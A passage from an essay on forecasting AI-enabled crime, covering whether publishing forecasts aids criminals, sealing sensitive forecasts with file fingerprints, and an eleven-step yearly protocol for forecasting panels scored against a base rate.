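If none of this is possible, forecasters should name in advance the measures that would excuse a failed forecast. Judges would mark a failed forecast as "possibly prevented" only if someone adopted one of those measures before the deadline. They should report the score with and without these forecasts, because many excused failures would also be a warning sign.

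### Does a published forecast help criminals?

A forecast could give an offender an idea, but this is hard to test because offenders seldom say where their ideas come from. The history of voice cloning suggests that a lack of ideas is often not what prevents a crime, because the technique was public knowledge for about 20 years before the first well-documented fraud that used it. Offenders also learn from each other's successes, which are better evidence that a crime is profitable than an institute's forecast.

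Publishing a forecast is riskier when it includes details that aren't public, such as a working method or the name of a poorly protected target. Criminals could also take a high probability as a sign that experts expect the method to make money. But secrecy also does harm, because companies can't prepare for a crime they haven't heard of and outsiders can't check the forecast.

An institute can keep most of the benefit of publishing a forecast, and avoid most of the danger, by giving the event, the date and the probability but not the criminals' method. For example, it could publish "a 30% chance that criminals will defeat a bank's face check and steal $1 million in 2027". It can seal the few forecasts that are dangerous even in this form. If it publishes a digital fingerprint of the sealed file, a short code that changes if anyone alters the text, outsiders can later confirm that nobody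 edited it. The institute must fix the opening date in advance, or it could open only the forecasts that came true.

### A protocol for 2027

A police force or research institute could run the following yearly cycle with about 20 volunteers and a small staff.

1. **Appoint two separate groups in January 2027.** About 15 people make forecasts, and three to five others write the questions and act as judges. The forecasters should include an investigator who reads criminal forums, a fraud specialist from a bank, an AI researcher and somebody from a charity for victims of sexual abuse.
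2. **Write 40 questions.** For example, 25 could be yes-or-no questions about 2027, five could ask for the date of a first case, five for yearly counts and five for pairs of conditional forecasts. Most of the yes-or-no questions should concern events that the judges think have a 20–80% chance.
3. **Name a source and a substitute for each question.** Several questions in the White Hat tournament had no answer because companies stopped publishing the statistics they depended on.
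4. **Fix the base-rate forecast before anyone else answers.** Use last year's result for repeated questions. For new ones, use the share of similar past events that happened, as estimated by someone outside the panel.
5. **Collect the forecasts in two anonymous rounds, as in a Delphi.** Each answer is a number from 1% to 99%. Keep both sets, because the first may turn out to be more accurate.
6. **Ask for an open list.** Each forecaster names up to ten new crimes that the questions don't cover, with the chance that each will appear by the end of 2029. The judges attach a list of crimes already known.
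7. **Lock everything by 1 March.** Leave a complete copy with an outside body, publish the harmless forecasts and publish fingerprints of the sealed ones. Ignore any evidence from before the lock when settling the questions.
8. **Keep two logs during the year.** A person who hasn't seen the forecasts records new crimes as they come to light. Someone else records new safeguards, with the dates on which they took effect.
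9. **Settle the questions on 30 June 2028.** Two judges, with a third as tie-breaker, apply the resolution criteria and publish the number of questions they could not settle, with the reasons.
10. **Publish all the scores, including the bad ones.** Give the Brier score as the main result and the logarithmic score beside it, always next to the base-rate forecaster's score on the same questions. Report ranges, dates and lists separately, and don't give a prize only for first place, because that tempts people to gamble on extreme answers.
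11. **Repeat the cycle every year, with at least 15 questions in identical wording.** One year's results may be enough to show a large lead over the base rate. Wait for several years of results before correcting the panel's probabilities, and test any correction on new forecasts before using it in public warnings.
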